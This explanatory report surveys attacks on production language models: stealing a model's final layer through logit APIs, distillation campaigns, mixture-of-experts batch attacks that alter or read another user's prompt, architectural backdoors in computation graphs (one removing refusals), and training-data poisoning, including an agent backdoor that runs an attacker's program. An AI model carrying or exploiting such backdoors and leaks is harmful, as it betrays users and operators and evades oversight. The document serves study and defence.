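| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
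| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. For ada and babbage, the recovered layers matched the real weights with errors of 0.0005 and 0.0007 after alignment. The team claims in the text of the paper that full recovery worked on all five models, but states in the notes to the results table that it recovered only the widths of the last three, to protect the weights.

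The team could also tell from the log-probabilities which of two common methods ada and babbage use to rescale their hidden states. They couldn't run this test on the GPT-3.5 models because they had already deleted the data from those models for security.

### Disclosure and fixes

The team recounts the attack's history in a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). They had the idea in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on the APIs of commercial chatbots. They built a working attack in November, and in December they notified the companies, including several whose services were not vulnerable to this version of the attack. Google changed its API after a standard 90-day disclosure period, OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024, and the team then released the paper.

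The researchers published the method and proofs in full. They withheld the widths of the GPT-3.5 models at OpenAI's request, and deleted everything they had extracted. They published the widths of ada, babbage and babbage-002 because OpenAI had retired those models. ICML accepted the paper for its 2024 conference and gave it a best paper award, according to the TWIML AI podcast episode *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model with Nicholas Carlini*.

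Both companies restricted the use of score adjustments together with log-probabilities, which makes the attack more expensive but still possible. Carlini and colleagues also found a way to recover logits from the chosen tokens alone, as long as customers can adjust scores. It takes 3.7 requests per logit, compared with 0.25 for their best method with log-probabilities. Anthropic had never let customers adjust scores, so its API was not vulnerable.

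This weakness had a quick remedy because the companies could change the API and leave the model alone. The other defences that the team considered all have a price:

- Removing score adjustments altogether would stop the attack, but customers use them to control what a model writes. A simple list of forbidden tokens would preserve part of that function.
- Random noise in the scores makes the stolen layer less accurate, and the answers less useful.
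- A developer can add false dimensions to the final layer. The team made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 wide in this way, which would mislead an attacker about its size.
- A different final layer, with a nonlinear step inside it, would remove the low-rank structure, but at a high computing cost.

### The same discovery at the University of Southern California

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta at the University of Southern California found the same weakness independently. For *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), they collected nearly 6,000 sets of log-probabilities from a version of gpt-3.5-turbo between 1 and 19 February 2024. Carlini's team had already notified OpenAI, but the company had not yet changed its API.

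The researchers in California found that their singular values fell sharply between 4,600 and 4,650. Developers usually choose powers of two for the width, so the researchers guessed that the true figure was 4,096 and that about 500 faulty answers had added false dimensions. Such errors are plausible, since they had noticed that OpenAI's API gave slightly different results for identical requests. They published 4,096 without confirmation from OpenAI, so it remains an estimate. Carlini's team withheld the number OpenAI had confirmed to them.

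They inferred from the width that gpt-3.5-turbo probably used around 7 billion parameters for each token, as other models of that width do. They added that the total could be much higher if the model was a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks.

Carlini's team treated the leak as a vulnerability to report and close, while Finlayson and colleagues thought companies should consider leaving it open because it lets customers check what they are paying for. The subspace of a model's possible outputs works as its signature. In a test on Pythia, a family of open-weight models with versions saved at many stages of training, an output from one version fitted that version's subspace but not those of the versions saved just before and after it.

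A customer could use this to detect unannounced changes. If the logits for a prompt change but the subspace doesn't, the company has probably altered a hidden instruction or retrained only part of the model. If the subspace changes as well, the company has probably fine-tuned the whole model or replaced it. An auditor could also catch a company that sells someone else's open-weight model as its own, though a little fine-tuning would hide the copy.

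The California team doubted OpenAI's fix, which appeared to rely on making the attack too slow. Once anyone has mapped the subspace, an attacker needs only about d scores from a new answer to calculate all the others. The team estimated that, for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, this would cut the requests per answer from 25,000 to 800. The estimate assumes an API that still returns log-probabilities, but the shortcut also reduces the work when the API doesn't return them.

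In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues used only 20 log-probabilities to find out how many bits a model uses for its logits. They searched for the constant shift, described above, that turns the log-probabilities back into numbers that a given format can represent. They concluded that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used 32-bit numbers and that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit format.

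### From stolen weights to copied abilities

The final layer is a small part of a model, about 2% of the weights in LLaMA 7B. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the recovered layer and no obvious way to reach the next one. The low-rank argument requires a purely linear step between the hidden state and the output, and the earlier layers contain nonlinear steps. The paper mattered because it showed that extracting exact parameters from a commercial language model was possible.

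A competitor may be able to copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a strong model and trains a weaker one, which has different weights, on the answers. Labs routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Distillation becomes a security problem when the strong model belongs to another company that forbids it.

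Carlini's team ended their paper by asking whether attacks like theirs were any more dangerous than distillation. In the blog post *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, they wrote that most researchers, themselves included, had assumed that stealing or distilling a model would generally cost at least as much as training a new one. The labs no longer seem to believe this about distillation.

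Google DeepMind now employs people specifically to prevent it. In November 2025, the company advertised for a *Research Scientist/Engineer, Model Threat Defense* to detect unauthorised distillation of Gemini, make the models harder to distil, measure how much those defences reduce performance, and publish the research. A companion role, *Research Scientist/Engineer, Counter Abuse Specialist, Model Threat Defense*, is closer to fraud prevention and involves looking for new attacks in usage data and coordinating the response to large campaigns. Both jobs pay $166,000 to $244,000 before bonus and shares. The company asks for a doctorate, or a lower degree with at least two years in industry, only for the first.

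Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes one such campaign. Someone sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts designed to make it reveal its full reasoning, which users normally see only in summary. The range of tasks and languages suggested an attempt to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google said its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning. It attributed the extraction attempts it saw during 2025 to private companies and researchers around the world, and said it had seen no direct attacks on its models by the government-backed hacking groups it tracks. Google also has defences that can make a model trained on Gemini's answers perform worse, but it did not explain how they work.

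Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusation.

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI repeated the accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named six companies, the three Anthropic had accused and Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. They said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy. China rejected the claims and threatened countermeasures if the United States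 used them to hold back Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

Evidence of distillation is harder to check than Carlini's results. OpenAI could compare his team's numbers with its own weights, and anyone can repeat the experiment on an open-weight model. A lab that suspects distillation can see the accounts and the prompts, but usually not what the customer did with the answers. It therefore has to infer how much those answers contributed to another model, and it has a commercial interest in the conclusion. The line between theft and normal practice is also disputed. Tom's Hardware points out that critics could accuse American labs of training their own models on pirated books and scraped articles.

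Distillation is also much harder to stop. Google and OpenAI could restrict two API features that most customers never needed together, but distillation uses the model's answers, which are what customers pay for. Labs can close suspicious accounts and hide a model's reasoning, but they have less control over past conversations. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign developers have been buying logs of these conversations from third parties with legitimate accounts.

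## Weaknesses in the architecture itself

A model's architecture is the operations it performs and the connections between them, as opposed to its weights. Carlini's team could calculate a model's final layer because of the layer's shape, whatever the model had learned. Researchers have found two other weaknesses in architectures. In some mixture-of-experts models, one customer's prompt can change another customer's answer or reveal the other customer's prompt. And someone who supplies a model can build a backdoor into its operations, where retraining can't remove it. Ilia Shumailov is an author of all five main papers on these weaknesses, two written with university colleagues and three at Google DeepMind.

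### How experts run out of room

Servers make better use of their hardware by processing requests from several users together, as an inference batch. In most models, each user gets the answer they would have got alone, but in a mixture of experts, one user's request can affect another user's answer.

In each mixture-of-experts layer, a router scores the experts for every token and sends the token to the best one or two. This saves work. Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, has 46.7 billion parameters but uses only 12.9 billion for each token. The saving shrinks if most tokens go to one popular expert while the others sit idle, so many implementations limit how many tokens each expert may take from a batch. This limit is the expert's capacity:

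capacity = k × C × B × T / n

Here k is the number of experts per token, B the number of requests in the batch, T the number of tokens in each request and n the number of experts. C is a margin the operator chooses.

Suppose that Alice and Bob each send four tokens to a model with four experts, that each token goes to one expert, and that C is 1. Each expert has room for 1 × 1 × 2 × 4 / 4 = 2 tokens. Alice's request comes first, and two of her tokens go to the first expert. If one of Bob's tokens is also routed there, the expert is full and the layer drops the token. The dropped token continues to the next layer without the expert's contribution, so the later layers work with slightly different numbers and Bob may get a different answer. If Alice had written something else, the expert might have had room for Bob's token. Some implementations send the surplus token to another expert, which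 also makes Bob's answer depend on Alice's request.

### Changing another user's answer

In *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), all at Google DeepMind, used this dependence to make a model get a sum wrong. They attacked Mixtral-8x7B, which has eight experts in each layer and sends each token to two of them. Mistral's version has no capacity limit and is not vulnerable, so the team added a limit for the experiment. They assumed an attacker with black-box access who also sees the logits, writes seven of the eight requests in the batch, and always puts the victim's request last.

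The victim asked for the sum of 1 and 1. Without an attack, the model only slightly preferred the correct answer, giving "2" a probability of 25.9% and "1" about 20%, so a small disturbance was enough to change the result. The attacker started with random text, repeatedly changed some of it, and kept any change that reduced the correct answer's lead. After 60 rounds, the attacker's tokens had filled one expert to capacity, so the layer dropped the victim's token that was routed to it, and "1" became the most likely answer.

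The attack worked when each expert had room for 20% or 40% of the tokens in the batch, and failed at 50% and above. It also failed when the victim's request came first in the batch. The team then tried the same seven requests in batches with two other sums, one at a time. The model got one sum wrong and answered the other correctly with slightly less confidence, which Hayes and colleagues call anecdotal evidence that the attack transfers. In a separate test, the attacker had white-box access and could watch an expert fill up. One expert had been processing six of the victim's 12 tokens, and within 28 rounds the attacker made it drop all six.

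Removing the capacity limit is the only complete defence in the paper, but it gives up the efficiency the limit was meant to provide. An operator can also shuffle the requests in each batch, give the experts more spare capacity, or choose experts partly at random. All three measures stopped the attack, but the team tested them only against its original random search, which it expects to be extremely inefficient. For a sensitive request, the team suggests running the batch twice in different orders and investigating any significant difference between the answers.

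*Characterizing Recoverable Expert-Utilization Signatures in Fine-Tuned Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) lists the paper among those of a NeurIPS 2024 workshop on safe generative AI.

### Reading another user's prompt

Eight months later, the same three researchers and Carlini found a way to steal text using token dropping. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) describes the attack, which needs expert-choice routing, in which each expert takes the highest-scoring tokens from the whole batch until it is full.

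The leak comes from ties. Suppose the attacker has worked out all of a victim's message up to a certain letter. The attacker submits the same text with a guess for the next letter. If the guess is right, the victim's letter and the attacker's get exactly the same score. The attacker also adds requests that fill the expert except for one place, so it has to choose between two equal tokens, and it takes the one that comes first. The attacker then sends everything twice, once with the guess ahead of the victim's message and once behind it:

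| Score of the guess | Guess comes first | Guess comes second |
|---|---|---|
| Higher than the victim's token | Processed | Processed |
| Lower than the victim's token | Dropped | Dropped |
| Equal, because the guess is right | Processed | Dropped |

The result depends on the order only if the guess is correct. The attacker can see the difference in the answer to their own request and then moves on to the next letter.

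The team tested the attack on the first two blocks of Mixtral-8x7B. They replaced its router with an expert-choice router and rounded some of the numbers so that exact ties would occur. The secret messages were the 1,000 most common English words, and the attacker had to choose among 26 letters and a space. The attack recovered 996 of the words in full and 4,833 of the 4,838 characters. It needed an average of about 100 requests per character. An attacker who suspects what the whole message says can check that guess with two requests.

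The method also relies on how PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, breaks ties. The version in the experiment reliably kept equal entries in their original order on a graphics processor if the list had more than 32 entries, but not on an ordinary processor.

Most of the computing happens on the attacker's own copy of the model. To interpret an answer, the attacker has to know which experts processed a token, and a model with D layers of N experts has 2^(D×N) possible combinations. Two layers of eight experts give 65,536, and four layers would give about 4.3 billion. A real attacker would also have to guess among Mixtral's 32,000 tokens instead of 27 characters, so trying them in order would take more than a thousand times as many guesses.

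Yona and colleagues say that these requirements currently make the attack infeasible against real systems. They expect improvements, such as using a language model to suggest likely next words, and believe a black-box version is possible. They mainly recommend keeping different users' data independent within a batch. Randomising the capacity, order or routing would also disrupt the attack, which depends on filling the expert precisely.

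### How much an attacker controls

Shared batches are common, but an outsider would rarely control one. Yona's team assumed that the attacker has white-box access, decides where each request goes in the batch, and can have the victim's message processed repeatedly alongside their own requests. On a busy public service, the attacker can't choose whose requests share the batch. A quiet server, such as one running a company's internal model at night, is a better target because a burst of requests could fill most of a batch. Even there, the victim would have to keep sending the same text, as an automated job might.

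Spoiling a stranger's answer requires less, because the attacker only needs to share one batch with them. But the attacker doesn't know what the stranger will ask, and an attack prepared for one prompt has been shown to work on another only with two arithmetic problems. So far, both attacks mainly give developers a reason to check whether their routing lets users affect each other. Neither paper mentions telling a developer before publication. The researchers had to alter Mixtral to make it vulnerable, so Mistral had nothing to fix, and they published both methods in detail.

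In 2026, researchers looked for leaks in other parts of the serving system. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) concerns an attacker who learns which experts processed each token. According to the paper, this information is nearly as revealing as the text, so operators should treat records of it as sensitive. The authors did not cover how an attacker might obtain it from hardware measurements, and they describe their work as more theory than practical attack.

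*Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) examines how much work the experts do. In one experiment, a server processes 15 sessions of public text together with one private session. For each token, the public sessions all use the same six experts in a given layer, so the server runs those six plus any others the private session uses. An outsider can't see how many experts are active and would have to infer it from the time the server takes. The researchers had to measure how that time relates to the number of active experts.

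### Backdoors in the computation graph

To put a backdoor in a model's architecture, an attacker must be able to change the model before the victim gets it. Software represents the architecture as a computation graph. Each node in the graph is an operation, such as a multiplication, and each connection carries numbers to the next operation. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022), Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues hid a backdoor in the graph of an image classifier. They worked at the universities of Cambridge and Toronto and at the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre.

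They added a second path from the original image to a late layer. A few fixed operations on this path measure whether a small area contains both very light and very dark pixels. The result is close to zero for most images, but very large for one with a tiny checkerboard in the corner. The path adds this number to the late layer, where a large value overwhelms the information the classifier has extracted from the image.

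Retraining can't remove the detector because training changes only the weights, and the detector has none. The path has to start at the original image because the attacker can't predict how layers with new weights would change the trigger. The detector also must not respond to ordinary images during training, or the rest of the network can learn to cancel it out.

The team compared the architectural backdoor with two backdoors held in the weights, one made by poisoning the training data and the other by editing a trained model's weights by hand. All three worked when the victim used the model as supplied. With the architectural backdoor, the classifier was 80.2% accurate on ordinary images and 10.0% on images with the trigger, which is no better than guessing among ten categories.

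The results differed once the victim trained the model further. When the team fine-tuned a classifier of German traffic signs on Belgian ones, the hand-edited backdoor disappeared after one pass through the data and the poisoned one gradually faded, but the architectural one remained. When the team retrained the models from scratch to recognise celebrities, only the architectural backdoor still worked, and its trigger cut the model's accuracy to about an eighth. In the paper's examples, the model labelled every face with a checkerboard on it as Will Smith. But the attacker can't choose which wrong answer the model gives. Bober-Irizar and colleagues published the work in 2023 at CVPR, a computer vision conference.

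Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles*, removed most of these limits. They showed that a few simple arithmetic operations can act as a logic gate, and that an attacker can combine such gates to recognise any chosen pattern. Let f(x) be the normal output for an input x, and let d(x) be a detector that gives 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. A simple backdoored model computes

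f*(x) = f(x) × (1 − d(x))

On ordinary inputs, this is the same as f(x). When the trigger is present, the output is zero whatever the weights in f are. The zero also stops the training signal from reaching those weights, so a defender can't remove the backdoor by training the model on triggered images with the right labels. Other versions force an answer that the attacker chooses. Langford's team imagine a driver who publishes a model for reading number plates that misreads any plate with a certain sticker next to it. The backdoor would remain even if a company downloaded the model and fine-tuned it on images from its own cameras.

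Langford and colleagues built 12 types of architectural backdoor for a paper published at IEEE S&P in 2025. The types differ in how they detect the trigger, how the signal travels through the network and whether the attacker chooses the result. All 12 worked every time, and none reduced accuracy on ordinary images. A clean network and a backdoored one that started from the same random seed finished training with identical weights. The median backdoor took nine lines of code and made the model 5.4% slower.

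### Whether people notice

Langford's team also asked 11 people at a university, mostly undergraduates and doctoral students, to look at the code of image models. In the first part, the participants had one minute to read each of two models and then said which they preferred. When one of the two had a backdoor, they chose that one 33% of the time. Their reasons concerned familiarity, simplicity and coding style.

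In the second part, participants had two minutes per model and knew that it might contain a backdoor. The headline result is that they found the backdoor 37% of the time, or in 11 of the 30 examinations of backdoored models. The text of the paper instead gives 10 out of 55, a total that includes 25 examinations of clean models. Participants also suspected harmless code, most often standard code that downloads weights from someone else's website. The authors say the sample is too small for statistical conclusions and call the results anecdotal.

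A later study, *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026), supports the same conclusion. It asked 14 reviewers to choose between clean and backdoored code for two models that handle images and text. Eight preferred the backdoored version of the first model, and ten preferred the backdoored version of the second. After a warning that there might be a backdoor, one reviewer found the mechanism in the first model and nobody found it in the second. Both studies were small, and neither tested professional security auditors who had days to spend and a trusted copy for comparison.

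In January 2024, Langford's team asked two chatbots to find the backdoors in six models. GPT-3.5 found none. Google's Bard found many and generally did better than the human participants, but it also often flagged harmless parts. Current models may do much better.

### Theft within an inference batch

Most earlier backdoors let attackers change the result only for their own input, such as a photograph of their number plate. In *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) used an architectural backdoor against other people whose requests were in the same batch. Küchler, of ETH Zurich, did the work as a student researcher at Google DeepMind, where his co-authors worked. The attacker alters the model's graph before a company deploys it, then later sends the company's service a request containing the trigger,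 which an ordinary customer can do. Unlike the expert-choice attack, this one doesn't require the batch to meet precise conditions, because the backdoor itself moves the data.

The team built three attacks on language models:

- One copies the victim's answer to the attacker.
- Another replaces the victim's answer with one that the attacker controls.
- A third steers the victim's answer by changing the model's internal state, for example towards a refusal.

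The first two copy data from one position in the batch to another, so they work whenever the trigger is present. They can't copy the victim's prompt, because the backdoor acts after the model has read it. Steering avoids this limit by making the model repeat the user's question at the start of its answer, so an attacker who obtains the answer also gets the question.

The team tested steering on three open-weight models with 100 text samples. With the best choice of layer, Gemma-2B-IT repeated the question in 88% of cases, Apertus-8B-Instruct in 99% and Qwen2-VL-2B-Instruct in 100%. Without the backdoor, the rates were between 5% and 8%. A poor choice of layer reduced Gemma's rate to 7%, but an attacker can test all the layers in advance. The backdoor could also make each model refuse every request. Targeting a particular person is harder, because the attacker doesn't control who shares the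 batch. The team considers indiscriminate attacks, such as eavesdropping or phishing, the more serious threat.

### Proving that users stay separate

Küchler and colleagues also built a defence, the Batch Isolation Checker, which inspects a model's computation graph before anyone uses the model. It gives each user's input a label and follows the labels through every operation. If an operation combines two numbers, the result carries the labels of both. A model passes if each user's output carries only that user's label, which proves that no other user's input can affect that output.

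The checker stores only the lowest and highest labels for each number, because tracking every label would take a lot of computing resources. A number that depends only on user 2 has the pair (2, 2). If the model multiplies it by a weight, which belongs to no user, the pair stays the same. If the model adds a number from user 5, the pair becomes (2, 5), and the two different values show that the result mixes data from more than one user. Later operations can widen the gap between the two values but never close it, so the mixing stays detectable.

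The team ran the checker on 1,680 model files from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. It proved 361 of them safe and found leaks in 269. It did neither for the other 1,050, presumably because they failed an earlier step. The checker needs the size of every set of numbers, the dimension that separates the users, and a rule for every operation in the graph. Even the most complex models took less than 30 minutes to check.

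All 269 leaks came from dynamic quantization, not deliberate backdoors. Dynamic quantization saves memory by rounding numbers to 256 levels spread between the lowest and highest values. In these models, that range covers the whole batch. If Bob's values lie between −1 and 1, the levels are about 0.008 apart. If Alice's request in the same batch contains values from −10 to 10, the gap grows to about 0.08, and a value of 0.02 in Bob's request is rounded to 0. Küchler and colleagues thought this would be difficult to exploit. *Quantamination* (2026), a later paper on the same flaw, concludes that dynamic quantization does leak users' data across the batch.

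The checker's proof applies only to the input sizes that the team tested, so an operator has to check every size in use. Otherwise, a backdoor could activate at an untested size. The proof doesn't cover timing leaks, and it assumes that the software that later compiles the graph does so faithfully. The checker also tests only whether users affect each other, so it would miss a backdoor like the one in the number-plate reader, which changes the result only for the person who supplies the trigger.

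The researchers released the checker as open source, and the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning accepted the paper. The main text doesn't mention any contact with the owners of the 269 files before publication.

### What inspection can find

Code, graph and weights each reveal different flaws:

| Flaw | Source code | Computation graph | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in the weights | Looks normal | Looks normal | Contain the backdoor, but it is hard to recognise |
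| Architectural backdoor | May show it, though reviewers often miss it | Shows the extra operations, though they may look harmless | Look normal |
| Limited expert capacity | Shows the limit and the routing rule | Shows that users affect each other | Look normal |

The graph is a better place than the source code to look for an architectural backdoor, because an attacker can add one after the code is finished. In *ShadowLogic* (2025), small changes to a language model's graph produced a backdoor that removes the model's refusals. The weights stayed the same, so checking only the weights would not have revealed it. The paper recommends computing a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the approved graph and comparing it with the hash of the deployed graph.

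Without an approved copy to compare against, the inspector has to judge whether the graph looks suspicious. Langford's team suggest checking the graph after the compiler has finished changing it, and looking for separate paths and long chains of operations with no weights. But large models without backdoors can have these features too, and one common tool for drawing graphs leaves out operations without weights, which hides most of these backdoors. Banning particular operations won't help much either, since the team found 1,067 ways to build the same logic gate from four operations.

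Retraining from scratch on clean data removes a backdoor in the weights, and fine-tuning may weaken one. According to the 2025 survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, neither works on an architectural backdoor, and nor does cleaning the training data. Rewriting the architecture from a trusted source does work. If the attacker changed only the graph, a user can keep the downloaded weights and load them into a clean copy of the architecture. Langford's team also tried adding small trainable layers before and after the suspect model. These distort the trigger before it reaches the detector, and they disrupted the backdoors with little loss of accuracy.

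### The model supply chain

These defences matter most to organisations that use other people's models. Küchler and colleagues think code review may deter a rogue employee at a frontier lab, and that the main risk comes later, when third parties convert a model to another format or publish a fine-tuned copy. A user may recognise the model's name but not know who last changed the file. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, and cites research showing that dependencies between models are often implicit and poorly tracked.

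A download may also include other parts that an attacker can alter. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists several, including tokenizers, which split text into tokens, and adapters, small add-ons that change a model's behaviour without modifying its main weights. Some model repositories include code that runs as soon as the user loads the model. The survey recommends methods from ordinary software security, such as digital signatures, loading models in an isolated environment, and a bill of materials that lists every component.

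A signature shows who published a file and that nobody has changed it since, but it can't show that the publisher's version was clean. A customer who wants that assurance needs the model's history, from the training data and architecture to the compiler. Langford's team argue that this history is the only sound basis for trust.

LASR, the British partnership, works on the organisational side of the problem. With its support, Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre and Plexal wrote *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), which describes supply chains that have become global and increasingly opaque, with possible gaps in accountability. The report's main product is a working taxonomy of the components of an AI system, meant to give buyers and suppliers a common vocabulary. LASR has also asked small and medium-sized British companies for products that secure the supply chain, with sponsorship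 from Cisco and the government, according to Plexal's *LASR reveals AI supply chain security startups*. One aim is to deploy and monitor AI safely on local equipment in critical national infrastructure, where a hidden component could do much more damage than in a research model.

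## Poisoned training data

An attacker can poison a model's training data by writing text that a developer later collects, whereas putting a backdoor in a computation graph requires altering the model itself. Frontier labs train their models on public web text, including blog posts and personal websites, so almost anyone can contribute to the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a simple backdoor in models of four sizes with 250 documents. The largest model had over 20 times as much training data as the smallest but needed no more poisoned documents. The researchers worked at UK AISI, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Oxford and ETH Zurich.

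### Why large models looked safer

Researchers used to measure poisoned data as a share of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Yiming Zhang, Javier Rando and others showed that an attacker who controls 0.1% of the data can plant several kinds of backdoor. They trained models of all sizes on the same amount of text, so they couldn't tell whether the share or the number of poisoned documents mattered.

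The difference matters because larger models normally train on more text. Chinchilla-optimal training, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, calls for 20 tokens per parameter. A model with 600 million parameters would get 12 billion tokens, and one with 13 billion would get 260 billion. The poisoned documents in the joint study averaged 1,680 tokens, so 0.1% of the data would be about 7,100 documents for the small model and 155,000 for the large one. If attackers needed a fixed share, frontier models would be the hardest to poison. But larger models also learn more from each example, and Souly and colleagues wanted to know whether this cancels out the dilution.

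### Training 72 models

The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on the amount of text the rule prescribes. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. To separate the effect of more data from that of a larger model, they also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount. They ran each of the 24 resulting combinations three times with different random seeds.

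The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. An attacker might use this to make a model useless whenever it reads a certain website, but the team chose it mainly because they could measure it during training. A backdoor that makes a model answer harmful requests, for example, can't be measured until the model has learned to refuse them.

They measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when each token is hard to predict from the ones before it. For a text of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

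perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + … + log pₙ) / n)

The team had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the average perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text is noticeably damaged. Text in which every token has a probability of 1/50 has a perplexity of 50.

### The same number in more data

The 250 documents contain 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens. As the dataset grows, their share shrinks:

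| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of 250 poisoned documents | Increase in perplexity near the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | About 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400 to 500 |

The poisoned share of the training data fell by a factor of about 22 from the smallest model to the largest, but the attack worked on all four and was, if anything, weakest on the smallest. With 500 poisoned documents, all four sizes ended with similar increases, between about 355 and 460. With 100, the attack failed at every size. Halving or doubling the clean data made little difference to how many poisoned documents a model had to be trained on before the backdoor appeared.

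A plausible explanation is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so more of it does little to weaken what the model has learned about the trigger. General damage to a model behaves differently. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a larger share of the training data and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed

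Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

where ε is the poisoned share, and C and a depend on the model's size and the stage of training. Clean data can therefore dilute general damage even if it leaves a backdoor in place.

Souly and colleagues also tried a subtler backdoor, which makes a model switch from English to German. To save money, they continued training a half-trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. The model needed more examples if many of them arrived in the same training step, perhaps because it has to learn the behaviour over several steps. Documents that an attacker posts on the web are unlikely to be concentrated in this way.

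### Poison in fine-tuning data

The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. For n clean and poisoned examples in total, β of them poisoned, the team fitted this formula to the attack success rate:

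ASR = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

According to the formula, an attacker needs only three or four more poisoned examples to reach the same success rate when there is 100 times as much data. The team warns that other formulas could fit the results equally well.

They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public API to switch to German. The attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and less than 0.1% of the largest.

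The number of poisoned examples needed depends on how the model is trained, though. In one experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo, the number needed for an 80% success rate rose from 20 to 90 when the team made the model learn more slowly from each example. The order of the examples mattered too. When all the poisoned examples came at the beginning of Llama's fine-tuning, enough clean data afterwards reduced the attack's success rate almost to zero.

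### Whether the backdoor survives

Souly and colleagues did not show that a backdoor from web text survives a realistic version of commercial models' later training. In a simplified test, they trained the poisoned Pythia to answer German questions in English, and the backdoor almost disappeared. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 corrective examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30%. But these examples directly contradicted the backdoor, and a real developer wouldn't know which behaviour to correct.

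Zhang and his co-authors had found backdoors to be more persistent with a larger share of poisoned data. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), three of their four backdoors measurably survived later training when 0.1% of the data was poisoned. The exception was the backdoor that removes refusals.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) raises two further objections to applying the 250-document result to frontier models. The backdoor made models produce gibberish, a much simpler behaviour than finding private data and sending it to someone. The largest model tested was also far smaller than the mixture-of-experts models that frontier labs use. Anthropic itself says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

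In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen et al. fine-tuned 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on poisoned data. They found that larger models generally picked up harmful behaviour from less exposure, though the Gemma-2 models showed the opposite trend.

### A harmful backdoor in an agent

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues, from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, tested a more harmful behaviour and a full course of later training. They trained three models from scratch, with poison in 0.1% of the web text, then turned them into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. This later training used only clean data and had three stages: example conversations, preferences between pairs of answers, and practice on tasks that a program can check. The backdoor made the agent issue a command that would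 download and run the attacker's program.

The team tried two triggers. One was ordinary text that could appear in the user's own request, and the other was a rare string that an attacker has to plant in something the agent reads. They gave the agent 32 attempts at each test request and counted a success if it issued the command at least once:

| Parameters | Trigger in the user's request | Planted rare string |
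|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Without a trigger, the poisoned models issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples, and they did as well as clean models on tests of ability. Writing the poisoned documents in another style cut the 92.7% rate to 3.2%.

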